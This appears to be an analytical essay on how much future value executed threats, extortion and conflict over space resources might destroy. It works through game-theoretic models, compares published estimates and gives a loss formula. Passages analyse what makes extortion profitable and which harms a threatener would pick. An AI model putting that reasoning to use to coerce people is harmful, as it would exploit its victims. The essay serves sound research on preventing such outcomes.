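# How Much Long-Run Value Would Executed Threats and Conflict Destroy?

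## What is an executed threat, and what is there to lose?

An executed threat is a harm that one party announces as the penalty for refusing a demand, and then carries out. A kidnapper who kills a hostage after the family refuses to pay has executed a threat. Researchers who study the long-run future are interested in executed threats because advanced AI may lead groups with very different values to bargain over the resources of space. A bargain could give each group much of what it wants. But a group could also demand concessions by threatening to create something another group finds terrible, and it may do so if the other group refuses. There are few direct estimates of how much value would be lost through such threats and open conflict between groups, and the question remains unsettled.

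### Bargaining over space

The scenario starts with AI systems that far exceed human abilities in science and engineering. With their help, people (or the AIs themselves) could settle other star systems and eventually other galaxies, and those in charge may disagree deeply about what to do there. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of the main recent treatments, is an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A note in the essay places most of the bargaining before widespread space settlement, so the parties would be trading options and claims on resources that nobody has reached yet.

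Distance is one reason to reach agreements early. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a parliament at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across that includes the Milky Way. Delegates from the edge would need 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take another 55 million to travel back. It looks much easier to divide up the reachable universe before the first self-replicating probes leave, though Tomasik doubts that the AIs sent out under such a deal would keep their original goals for billions of years.

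The deals would also have to be binding. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, and Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two ways this could work. Each AI could let the other inspect copies of it until both know what the other is committed to, or the two could build a successor system whose goal is to follow their treaty. The same ability could also be used for harm, since an AI that can bind itself to a treaty can perhaps also bind itself to carrying out a punishment.

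A compromise, or moral trade, is an agreement between groups with different values that each group prefers to no agreement. In a hopeful example from Forethought, most people hold fairly ordinary ethical views, on which a flourishing civilisation in one galaxy achieves nearly everything worth achieving. A minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and so always have a use for another galaxy. The majority keeps the Milky Way, the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies, and each group gets a future close to the best it could imagine.

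Tomasik uses made-up numbers to work through a less convenient case. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering there even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning a race to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values everywhere. If each side scores victory as 100 and defeat as 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for both. Suppose instead that they agree to remove many of the animals the ecologists care least about, mostly insects, and to keep the large animals and some copies of everything else. Both might rate that outcome at about 60, and they would get it for certain. Both sides gain because each gives up what it values least. Two groups that both want every galaxy, for incompatible purposes, have far less to offer each other.

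In Tomasik's account, the terms of a deal reflect each side's chance of winning if the two kept fighting. Forethought likewise notes that any bargain depends on what would happen without one. So a group can improve its share either by offering more or by making the other side worse off if there is no deal.

### Alice's button

Tobias Baumann, a researcher who writes on preventing large-scale suffering, gives a small model of the second method in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values money in proportion to the amount. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

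| What happens | Alice has | Bob has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

A payment only transfers money, but pressing the button destroys more than half of what the two own and leaves Alice worse off than if she had backed down. Her threat therefore works only if Bob believes she has committed herself, meaning she has taken a step that binds her to press even though pressing hurts her.

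Suppose she has, but Bob isn't sure of it. If this is their only encounter, he does better by paying whenever he thinks the chance that she will press is above one in ten, because paying loses him $1,000 for certain and refusing risks $10,000. For Alice, who will press if he refuses, threatening him is profitable on average whenever the chance that he gives in is above one in three. A threat can therefore be worth making even if it will probably fail and the expected damage is far larger than the threatener's expected gain. For example, if Bob refuses with a probability of 60%, Alice still gains $100 on average by threatening him, while the expected destruction, including her own costs, is $6,300.

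Real cases are more complicated. If Bob pays, others may learn that he pays, so giving in can cost him well over $1,000. Baumann also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's. If Bob is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, her button in effect costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 (assuming that he can go into debt). The threat is then worth making only if Alice has more than a 71% chance of being paid. Bob's button makes an attack less attractive to Alice, but more destructive if it happens.

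Alice commits extortion in the model when she threatens to make Bob worse off than if she had done nothing, in order to obtain a concession. Bob's use of the second button is retaliation, a harmful act that responds to someone else's harmful act and usually leaves both worse off. In trade, by contrast, the parties change what they do in a way that leaves both better off. Conflict means costly fighting or sabotage between parties, whether or not a threat came first. Clifton more precisely counts conflict as costly to the parties themselves when all of them would have preferred some other outcome. Alice pressing the button meets that test, since both would rather she had never made the threat.

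### Why threats and trade are hard to tell apart

All of these definitions rely on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is surprisingly hard to specify. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Stuart Armstrong calls this the default and uses it to define when a demand is extortion. The extorter must prefer the victim's surrender to every other outcome, while the victim must prefer the default to surrendering. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than dropping it or never having made it, and must leave the victim worse off than in the default. Alice's button meets all of these conditions. The last one distinguishes extortion from hard bargaining. A seller who names a final price also threatens to walk away, but a buyer who refuses still has everything they came with.

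The conditions are clear enough when everyone agrees on the default, but in real disputes people often disagree about it. In Armstrong's account of the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' default was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each government could therefore see the other as breaking the rules. The default is also hard to define when two people must trade food for water and both die without a deal. It is odd to call that outcome the default when neither would choose it, but any other default already assumes part of the deal.

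Philosophers have run into the same trouble with coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry explains that threats and offers share one logical form ("I will do this if and only if you do that"), so telling them apart requires a baseline for comparison. Robert Nozick's best-known test case is a slave owner who beats a slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to be treated. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Alan Wertheimer later compared the proposal with what the recipient ought to have, which often depends on their rights.

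Baumann's simpler candidate is what the threatener would have done if they were only maximising their own utility. This works for Alice, who would never press the button for its own sake. But a law that punishes bystanders for failing to help in an emergency would also count as extortion if the bystander is an egoist who would otherwise have walked past, even though most people have good reason to want such a law.

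The problem is worse for galaxies that nobody has reached, because they have no established pattern of ownership or conduct to serve as the baseline. In Tomasik's example, if the deep ecologists plan to fill a thousand planets with wild ecosystems because they love them, and the animal welfarists pay them to fill fewer, that is trade. If the ecologists announce ten thousand planets and include the extra nine thousand only to raise the price, that is extortion, and if they go ahead after a refusal, they have executed a threat. An observer who counted planets could not tell a sincere plan for ten thousand from a threat of the same size. This makes any figure for how often threats occur ambiguous, although the animals' suffering is the same in either case.

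Existing law offers limited help. Most legal systems prohibit blackmail and do not enforce contracts signed under duress. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* observes that no legal system has yet drawn a line that excludes value-destroying threats, and takes this as a sign that an objective line may be very hard to draw.

### Four kinds of loss

These writers worry most about the harm from executed threats. In Forethought's version of the story, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If she follows through, Bob would consider the result worse than an empty universe, whereas the dollars in the button example only disappear. Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to withhold something good. Forethought worries less about these threats, because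 a threatener can generally get more leverage from the same resources by threatening specific harms. Baumann counts threats among the s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

Resources surrendered to threateners are a loss even if nobody carries out a threat. If Bob gives Alice his $1,000 under threat, the money still exists, but if she spends it on things he considers worthless, by his values it is as much a loss as if it had been destroyed. Forethought adds that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people who are willing.

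Arms and defence also use up resources, starting long before anyone makes a demand. Baumann expects potential victims to build up counterthreats, form coalitions, and keep their wealth in forms that an extorter cannot use, such as knowledge. A stock of counterthreats may look just like preparation for extortion, so neighbours may arm in response. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) cites the standard model of an arms race, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is better off arming whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed.

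War can also destroy resources without any demand beforehand. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack now because the rival cannot credibly promise restraint later. Both would prefer a settlement, but they have no way to enforce one.

Reducing one of these losses can increase another. If every victim gave in immediately, there would be no executed threats but a lot of extortion. Strong deterrence might prevent both but require permanent spending on arms. A low rate of executed threats is therefore weak evidence by itself that bargaining has preserved most of the value at stake.

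### Measuring the loss

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) supplies a common scale for comparing such different losses. It measures the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The total extinction of Earth-originating life scores 0, and the best feasible future scores 1. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of one's own probability distribution over how valuable the future could be. A future that contains more bad than good scores below 0. The achievable value is the distance from 0 to 1, so a threat that lowers the future's score from 0.8 to 0.3 destroys half of the achievable value.

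A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one need not be barren or neutral, as one contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns. Today's world with all the harm and pain removed might score about that low on this scale, because the best feasible future is so much larger and better.

The share of value lost also depends on the moral view used to measure it. A galaxy of untouched wilderness might be close to perfect for a deep ecologist and far below zero for an animal welfarist. When Alice mistreats animals to punish Bob, the result is a disaster by Bob's values but hardly matters by hers. Views also differ in how value grows with resources. On some, it grows in proportion to resources without limit, while on others it reaches a ceiling, and losing a few thousand galaxies beyond that point makes no difference. Anyone who wants a single total therefore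 has to decide how to weigh the views against each other.

The central question is how a likely but limited gain from compromise compares with a small chance of something very bad. The gain is limited because no compromise can raise the future's value above 1. Whether the loss is also limited depends on the moral view. In Tomasik's illustrative numbers, compromise yields 0.6 and fighting yields 0.5. If bargaining also has a 1% chance of ending in executed threats and a future worth −1, as far below extinction as the best future is above it, the expected value of compromise falls only to 0.584, still well above fighting. If the bad outcome is worth −10 instead, the expected value falls to 0.494, slightly below fighting.

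## What estimates have been published?

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often groups would carry out threats over the resources of space, or of how much value would be lost if they did. The 1% chance that bargaining ends in executed threats, used in the example above, is an invented number. A contributor to *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s risks*, a question thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, knew of no public estimates for s-risks of any kind. Tobias Baumann, Jesse Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni, Lukas Finnveden, Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith have all written on conflict, bargaining or the long-run future, apparently without giving such a figure.

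The existing estimates are of related quantities, such as the value of the future as a whole or the chance that settling space increases suffering. Some may include losses from threats, but none shows how large those losses are.

### The value of the whole future

The most relevant estimate is the philosopher Will MacAskill's figure for the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best feasible future. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put this at less than 1%. Forethought reports that he moved closer to 10% after encountering some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, his essay with Fin Moorhouse, and then down slightly, to 5–10%, after analysing them in more depth.

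He reached the range by judgement, and the arguments behind it mostly concern whether people will aim at what is best. If there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, it may strike most people as alien and fail to motivate them. If there is none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two committed hedonists would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Trade is the main reason for optimism. On this account, much of the missing 90–95% is value that nobody tries to create. MacAskill and Moorhouse assign no separate share to threats.

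They do make a rough guess about what share of the people bargaining will be altruists. If one person in N has altruistic preferences, they suggest, then altruists will make up something like 10 in N of the people whose preferences are roughly linear in resources, meaning those who value each extra galaxy about as much as the last. So if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred people with linear preferences would be. This share affects how much altruists could gain from trade and how much a threatener could take from them, but not how often anyone would carry out a threat.

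In a forum post about the essay, Will MacAskill writes that partial moral agreement combined with trade is a good reason to expect a valuable future. He thinks it is enough to make the expected value comfortably above 1%, "at least when putting s-risks to the side (a big caveat!)". In the next sentence he adds that it isn't enough to get close to the ceiling, and gives 5–10% as his best guess. He doesn't repeat the caveat there, so it's unclear whether the range accounts for s-risks.

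The difference could be large, because a small share of bad futures would cancel an average this low. Suppose the 5–10% average leaves out all futures worse than extinction, and some futures turn out to be worth −1 instead. If about 5% of futures were that bad, they would cancel an average of 5%, and about 9% would cancel an average of 10%. If the bad futures are worth −10, a share between 0.5% and 1% would cancel the average.

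On either reading, the range can't be based on a careful estimate of threats, because MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have "not particularly dug into this issue, despite its importance". They make the qualitative judgment that threats could destroy most of the value of futures built on trade, or make those futures worse than extinction.

In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill describes views close to his own on which the chance of surviving this century is above 80% and a surviving civilisation can expect less than 10% of the best feasible value. Taking exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, while guaranteeing the best future for survivors would raise it to 80%. This supports working on the quality of the future whether survivors can expect 5% or 10% of the best feasible value. But that difference could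 determine whether the expected value stays positive once we subtract the damage from threats.

Other people start from a very different total. Aird's (2020) public database of existential-risk estimates, last updated in May 2020, includes one from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord gave humanity about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually achieving something close to the best future open to it. His estimate is at least five times as optimistic as MacAskill's if both philosophers mean the same thing by "close to the best", even though Ord's includes the risk of extinction and MacAskill's assumes survival. They may not, because MacAskill thinks that futures that look very good can still fall far short of the best, and Ord may be counting some of them as successes.

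### Space settlement, war and extinction

A second estimate is less relevant to this question than it may seem. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay last updated in July 2019, Tomasik (2011) gives a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. The estimate excludes happiness and all other goods, as well as any compromise between people who want to settle space and people who want to reduce suffering.

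Tomasik reaches this conclusion by comparing ways colonisation might reduce suffering with ways it might increase it. Settlers could send missions to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets, but nobody has found any such animals, and settlers could also spread Earth's wildlife to planets that have none. They might persuade aliens to run fewer cruel simulations, but they would probably run many simulations themselves. Tomasik also argues that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and that a civilisation that harnessed much more could run vastly more computation. This would increase total suffering unless suffering were extremely rare in that computation.

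In this reasoning, conflict matters mainly because of the planning it involves. AIs at war might simulate large numbers of hypothetical battles in fine detail, and the simulated combatants might be able to suffer. This could be terrible even if no one made a threat.

The 70% is also only a probability that suffering increases by any amount. Someone could accept it and still believe that the increase would be small, that the good in a settled universe would far outweigh it, and that nobody would ever execute a threat. It is also possible to reject the 70% but expect a small chance of extortion on an enormous scale.

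Two estimates of war risk cover only the next hundred years or so. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median probability of 4% that wars, including civil wars, would cause human extinction by 2100, according to Aird's database. Ord thought that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other, which is about 1.7 percentage points of his total of about one in six. His figure is broader because it includes the ways rivalry makes other dangers worse. The conference figure concerns extinction, which scores 0, but an executed threat between groups that have already survived could push the score below 0.

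Aird also records one method that could in principle apply to threats. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, estimated the long-run loss from nuclear war by multiplying the annual probability of a full-scale war, taken from earlier work, by the share of humanity's future potential that such a war would destroy. To estimate that share, he surveyed 31 researchers and got seven answers, including his own. The result was a loss of about 0.29% of future potential per year. Anders Sandberg, who adapted the model, got about 0.051%.

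Denkenberger and Sandberg differed by far more than a factor of six on a much milder disaster, a 10% shortfall in world agriculture. Denkenberger's figure was 0.15% a year and Sandberg's was 0.00023%, over 600 times smaller. Anyone multiplying the same two numbers for threats between advanced civilisations would have no past cases from which to estimate the first, and the second would depend heavily on their moral view.

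Aird warns that the database's entries are unlikely to be independent, since many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers or talked at length. The database has categories for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but not for threats or s-risks.

### Rankings and surveys

The closest thing to an expert judgement on threats is a ranking. According to a reply in *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s risks*, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on reducing s-risks, consider conflict between artificial general intelligences the most concerning s-risk. This is useful evidence about where specialists think the danger lies, but it is second-hand, and people join the group because they worry about such outcomes.

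A ranking also doesn't show how large a risk is. Conflict could come first with a probability of 20% or 0.1%, as long as the alternatives seem less worrying. "Concerning" can mean likely, severe, open to improvement through research, or some mixture. A small chance of conflict that researchers know how to reduce might reasonably rank above a larger danger that nobody knows how to address.

Surveys mostly don't ask how much value threats and conflict would destroy. In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and researchers in the field gave their probabilities of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The organisers also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive and which problems deserved more resources, but they didn't ask for a probability of conflict between AI systems or of astronomical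 suffering. The 25% is hard to convert into lost value because, as several respondents pointed out, humans could permanently lose power to successors who share many of their values, and such a future needn't be bad.

Forecasters can estimate value more directly by sorting futures into bands, from those that realise at least 95% of the possible value to those about as bad as physics allows, and giving each band a probability. This allows for outcomes worse than an empty universe. But the probabilities would have to be broken down by cause to show how much value executed threats and conflict would destroy. A civilisation could reach the bottom band through cruelty, indifference or a badly designed AI as well as through extortion, and futures with milder threats would fall across the higher bands.

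### Can many problems each cost a tenth of the future?

A top-down argument seems to avoid the need for the missing data. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made it in a 2019 interview with the research project AI Impacts, and Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, summarised it in a newsletter. Few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because if many did, there would be no value left. People should therefore start out sceptical of any claim that a new problem has an effect that large. Christiano was discussing the failure to align AI with human intentions, but the same reasoning would apply to threats.

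If each problem removes a tenth of whatever value the others leave, ten problems leave 35% of the original value and a hundred leave about 0.003%. It takes about 22 to reduce the total to 10% and about 28 to reduce it to 5%. How many problems of this size there can be therefore depends on how much value one thinks the future has. Ord's view allows for six or seven, while MacAskill's allows for more than twenty, which could easily include executed threats. The argument works well only for someone who is already fairly optimistic about the total.

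Readers of Rohin Shah's summary raised other objections. One imagined a series of death stars, each of which cuts the Earth's expected value by 90%. The value falls from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1, but never reaches zero. Another supposed that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each be enough to ruin the future alone. Humanity would then save all of the future's value by solving all three problems, but none of it by solving only one or two. The loss from each danger is 0% if it means what humanity would regain by removing that danger alone, and 100% if it means what the danger would destroy in an otherwise safe world.

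A better version of Christiano's argument concerns where expected value is concentrated. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a fragile world with a hundred problems that each cut its expected value by 10%, or in a robust world with none. The fragile world keeps about 0.003% of its value, so nearly all the expected value lies in the robust one. Someone deciding what to work on could sensibly plan for the robust world, where there is value to protect. This explains why a decision-maker might give little weight to long lists of disasters, but it doesn't make the robust world any more likely.

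This version of the argument fails for threats because it assumes that a ruined world is worth about zero. If groups carry out threats in the fragile world and its value ends at −1, it exactly cancels the value of the robust world, so we can't ignore the fragile world on the ground that it has little value left to lose. The top-down argument is a modest reason to doubt large claims about extinction-like losses, but hardly any reason to doubt large claims about losses that can take the future below zero.

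Despite the sceptical starting point, Christiano estimated that alignment failure reduces the future's expected value by about 10%, which he thought concerted effort might cut to 5%. Aird quotes him calling the 10% "kind of a random number" and predicting that he would give different numbers if asked again.

On the podcast AXRP in December 2021, Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He called this a minority of humanity's total shortfall from its potential, so most of the shortfall must have other causes. Conflict could be one of them, but he gave no breakdown. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described war as very costly and expected something like a strong world government in the very long run, after a long period in which many states and economic powers continue to exist. Such a government would presumably reduce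 conflict on Earth, but he gave no probability for it in that interview. His 2021 guess may not reflect his present view of the risk from AI.

### Lost compared with what?

A phrase like "10% worse" could mean a loss of 10% of the achievable value or 10% of the expected value. Suppose that, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, the expected value of the future would be 0.10 if nobody ever executed a threat, and is 0.08 because some groups will. Executed threats then destroy 2% of the achievable value, or 20% of the value that would otherwise be expected. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who sees only one may misjudge the loss by a factor of ten. Christiano spoke on AXRP of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, which suggests the first kind of percentage, whereas "reduces the expected value by 10%" more naturally suggests the second.

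Like the definition of extortion, any measure of loss needs a baseline. Measuring from the best feasible future counts far too much as loss. If two groups each want every galaxy and peacefully take half each, each group gets about half of the achievable value by its own standards. But both groups could never have had everything, so it would be odd to blame the shortfall on a failure to cooperate.

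One could instead imagine the same world with the problem removed and everything else unchanged. This works fairly well for a single executed threat. In the button example, the loss is the $10,500 that disappears when Alice presses. "Everything else unchanged" is harder to apply across a whole civilisation, because there are several ways to remove executed threats, and each would produce a different estimate of the value they destroy. If Alice loses only the ability to press the button, and Bob knows it, he keeps his money. If victims always give in, she takes some of it. If nobody can threaten anyone, people also lose the threats of retaliation that deter attacks.

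Tomasik's essay illustrates how much the baseline can matter, although it is about colonisation as a whole. Suppose a human civilisation guided by human values would create suffering worth −0.5, and an alien civilisation in the same region would create suffering worth −1. Human settlement is bad compared with an empty region. But if aliens would certainly arrive later, humans can halve the harm by settling there first.

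Tomasik then adds the possibility that a rogue AI or evolutionary pressure stops human values from guiding the settlement, making the result as bad as the aliens'. If the probability of this is 50%, human settlement has an expected value of −0.75, which is better than leaving the region alone only if the probability that aliens would otherwise colonise it is above 75%. The inputs are illustrative, and Tomasik doubts that anyone could defend a probability that high. Still, the example shows that whether the same human civilisation is harmful or helpful can depend on what would happen without it.

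The useful baseline for choosing between compromise and struggle is what would happen if the groups didn't bargain. That could be a war, a race that one side wins outright, or a future in which nobody plans anything. An estimate that doesn't specify this baseline can show that threats are terrible without showing whether bargaining makes things worse.

### Why so little is public

The lack of published estimates is partly deliberate. Forethought describes public writing on threats as very limited and explains that people are reluctant to spread their research widely because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely. Someone who has never thought of extorting others by creating suffering won't try it, and a threat won't work on a target who doesn't understand what is at stake.

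A good estimate would require the same information that a threatener wants: which harms each group finds worst, how easily someone could cause them, and how often victims give in. Publishing it could also change how much value threats destroy. Alice needs a better than one-in-three chance of being paid, so a credible study showing that 60% of victims pay would encourage people in her position, while a figure of 10% would discourage them.

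A threatener can also exploit moral doubts. Suppose someone demands resources and threatens to torture simulated people if refused. A total utilitarian who is certain that enough happiness can make up for any suffering can keep the resources and use them to create more than enough happiness to compensate, provided the resources go far enough. A person who suspects that extreme suffering outweighs any amount of happiness can't give this answer, and publishing that suspicion shows others what to threaten them with.

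These are decent reasons to keep detailed scenarios private, but weaker reasons to withhold an overall estimate. A researcher who wrote "I think there is a 3% chance that executed threats destroy more than half of the achievable value" would teach a potential extorter very little, and others could see how much specialists disagree. Readers couldn't check the reasoning behind such an estimate, but the same is true of Christiano's 10%.

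Secrecy may not be the main reason for the lack of published estimates. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite their own lack of research as well as the danger of publication, and there may be few people working on the question. The contributor who reported the Center on Long-Term Risk's ranking thought that its reasons might be hard to understand fully from the written posts without talking to the researchers, which suggests that outsiders know only part of the argument. The lack of published estimates doesn't show that specialists have found the risk to be small, or that they privately hold frightening numbers.

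### What each figure measures

A few other numbers are easy to mistake for direct estimates. The supposition that 1% of all resources goes to executed threats is an illustration, and Alberto Caballero estimated the number of hostile civilisations in the Milky Way, not the value they would destroy. The table groups the main figures by the conclusions they can support.

| Kind | Who and when | Figure | What it measures | Method |
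|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | None known | – | Value lost to executed threats | – |
| Illustration | Tomasik, last updated 2019 | 75% threshold | Chance of later alien colonisation above which human settlement means less suffering | Assumed values |
| Something else | MacAskill in Forethought, 2025 | 5–10% | Expected value of the future, given survival | Judgement |
| Something else | Ord in Aird, 2020 | About 50% | Chance of eventually achieving something close to the best future | Judgement |
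| Something else | Tomasik, last updated 2019 | About 70% | Chance that colonising space increases total suffering | Comparison of mechanisms |
| Something else | Christiano on AXRP, 2021 | 10–20% | Expected worsening of the future from failure to align AI | Judgement |
| Something else | 2008 conference in Aird | 4% | Chance of human extinction from wars by 2100 | Median of participants' answers |
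| Something else | Denkenberger in Aird, 2018 | 0.29% a year | Future potential lost to the risk of nuclear war | Probability multiplied by surveyed loss |
| Something else | Existential-risk leaders, 2026 | 25% | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 59 answers |
| Ranking | Center on Long-Term Risk, undated | First place | Concern about AI conflict relative to other s-risks | Researchers' judgement, reported second-hand |

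## How much value is lost when a given share of resources goes to threats?

Nobody knows how many resources groups would use to carry out threats, but we can calculate how much damage a given amount would do. In a footnote to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If bads and goods weigh equally, as classical utilitarians believe, even worst-case threats lower the value of the future by only two percentage points. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the same 1% makes the future worse than extinction.

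### The basic formula

The footnote gives no derivation, but a short formula reproduces both results. Set the total amount of resources to 1. A share f, the threat share, goes to executed threats. Everything else has an average value of v per unit of resources, where 1 is the value of the best use. Each unit spent on threats has a value of −k, where k is the badness weight: how much disvalue a unit of resources can create, relative to the value of its best use. The value of the future is then

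V = v(1 − f) − kf

In the footnote's example, v is 1 and f is 0.01. If k is 1, V is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Of the 0.02 lost, 0.01 is the good that the resources would otherwise have produced, and 0.01 is the harm itself. If k is 100, V is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

Without threats, V would equal v, so the loss is f(v + k). The harm cancels the good, and the future's value reaches zero, when f = v/(v + k). The table gives this break-even threat share for several values of v and k.

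| Value of everything else | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| v = 0.5 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.50% |
| v = 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| v = 0.05 | 4.8% | 0.50% | 0.05% |

The footnote's illustration is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes v = 1, meaning that people put all the remaining resources to their best use. MacAskill expects only 5–10% of the best feasible value. It is unclear whether that range already accounts for threats. If it doesn't, the bottom two rows apply, and a threat share of 1% brings the future's value to about zero with a k of only 10, since there is much less good to offset the harm.

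If v and k stay fixed, the expected loss depends only on the average of f. A 2% chance that half of all resources go to threats gives the same expected loss as a certainty that 1% will, although in the first case, most likely no threats would be carried out.

The formula also assumes that threats draw resources evenly from all other uses. In practice the resources come from the threatener, who might not have used them for anything the victim valued. The victim then loses only kf. This halves the loss when v and k are both 1, but makes little difference when k is much larger than v.

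### Surrender and defence

Suppose that victims surrender a share s of all resources, and that by their own values each surrendered unit is worth w in the threatener's hands. A further share d goes to arms and defence. The formula becomes

V = v(1 − f − s − d) + ws − kf

In an invented case, v is 1, victims surrender half of all resources to people who use them for things the victims consider worthless, and defence takes another 10%. V is then only 0.4, even though nobody executes a threat. With a k of 10, executed threats would have to use about 5.5% of all resources to lower V by the same amount.

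Surrender and defence can't by themselves push the future below zero, unless the threateners use what they gain for something actively bad. But they leave less good to offset any threats carried out later. Suppose a group controls a fifth of all resources, uses them perfectly and sees no value in what anyone else does. By its values v is 0.2, and if k is 10 the future stays positive as long as the threat share is below about 2%. If extorters take three quarters of the group's resources, v falls to 0.05 and the break-even threat share falls to 0.5%.

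Someone who gives weight to the values of both threateners and victims would count part of what victims surrender as a transfer rather than a loss, but an executed threat has no such offset.

The formula also implies a limit on the share of resources worth devoting to protection. Eliminating all executed threats gains f(v + k), while devoting a share d of resources to defence loses vd, so the limit is d = f(1 + k/v). If v is 1 and threats would otherwise take 1% of resources, the limit is 2% of all resources when k is 1 and 11% when k is 10. Forethought concludes that preventing value-destroying threats is worth considerable effort even if prevention takes a lot of resources. The formula supports this when k is large, but much more weakly when k is close to 1.

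### What the badness weight combines

The badness weight, k, combines a moral judgement with an engineering estimate. Suppose a unit of resources can produce c times as much suffering as happiness, and each unit of suffering matters m times as much as a unit of happiness. Then k = m × c. A k of 100 could reflect the view that suffering matters a hundred times as much as happiness (m = 100, c = 1), or a classical utilitarian's view that the two matter equally but the same resources can produce a hundred times as much suffering (m = 1, c = 100).

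The best-known position on c is that it equals 1. According to Knutsson (2017), Carl Shulman argued in a 2012 blog post that hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible would yield as many units per joule as hardware designed to produce pain. Shulman expected this by default because he saw no obvious reason why one should take more energy than the other.

Human experience seems to be evidence against this, because it is much easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapturous joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article on whether preventing existential catastrophe should be the sole priority for people who care about the long run, offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal can lose all its future offspring in the few minutes it takes to die, but nothing that happens in a few minutes can add as much to its reproductive success. Evolution therefore favored extreme pain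 more strongly than extreme joy. Designers of new minds would not be constrained by evolution, and could perhaps create joy as intense as the worst misery.

The Center for Reducing Suffering questions this in a reply to the evolutionary argument. If we act mainly to satisfy bothersome needs and desires, there may be no pleasures beyond perfect contentment. Some Epicurean views similarly treat the complete absence of pain as the limit of pleasure. If this is right, better engineering can't produce a state as good as extreme suffering is bad.

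Knutsson's more basic objection is that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One common proposal is to use the smallest difference a subject can notice as the unit, but a machine could be built to register enormous numbers of these differences without seeming to suffer especially badly. He also points out that Shulman's claim covers only how efficiently finished hardware runs. Designing a machine for suffering might be easier than designing one for happiness, which would matter to a threatener who needs a credible threat quickly.

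David Althaus raises a related difficulty about moral weight in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He compares two ratios, the weight a person gives to bads relative to goods and the amount of good they expect for each unit of bad. The future has positive expected value for that person if the second ratio is higher than the first. In an example from a footnote, goods and bads take equal resources to produce and there are 99 units of good for each unit of bad, so a person who weighs bads at 100 to 1 finds the future slightly negative.

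But a person's ratio may depend on the kind of suffering. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour. Her k is enormous for torture and small for depression, so a threatener who knew this would choose torture.

The main numerical estimate comes from a note by MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures*. He writes that bads like suffering should get somewhat more weight than goods under moral uncertainty, and his personal estimate, based on draft work, is around 4 to 10 times. He doesn't discuss production costs in the note, so the figure is best read as an estimate of m. If c is 1, the break-even threat share is 9–20% in an otherwise perfect future and 0.5–2.4% in a future otherwise worth 5–10% of the best.

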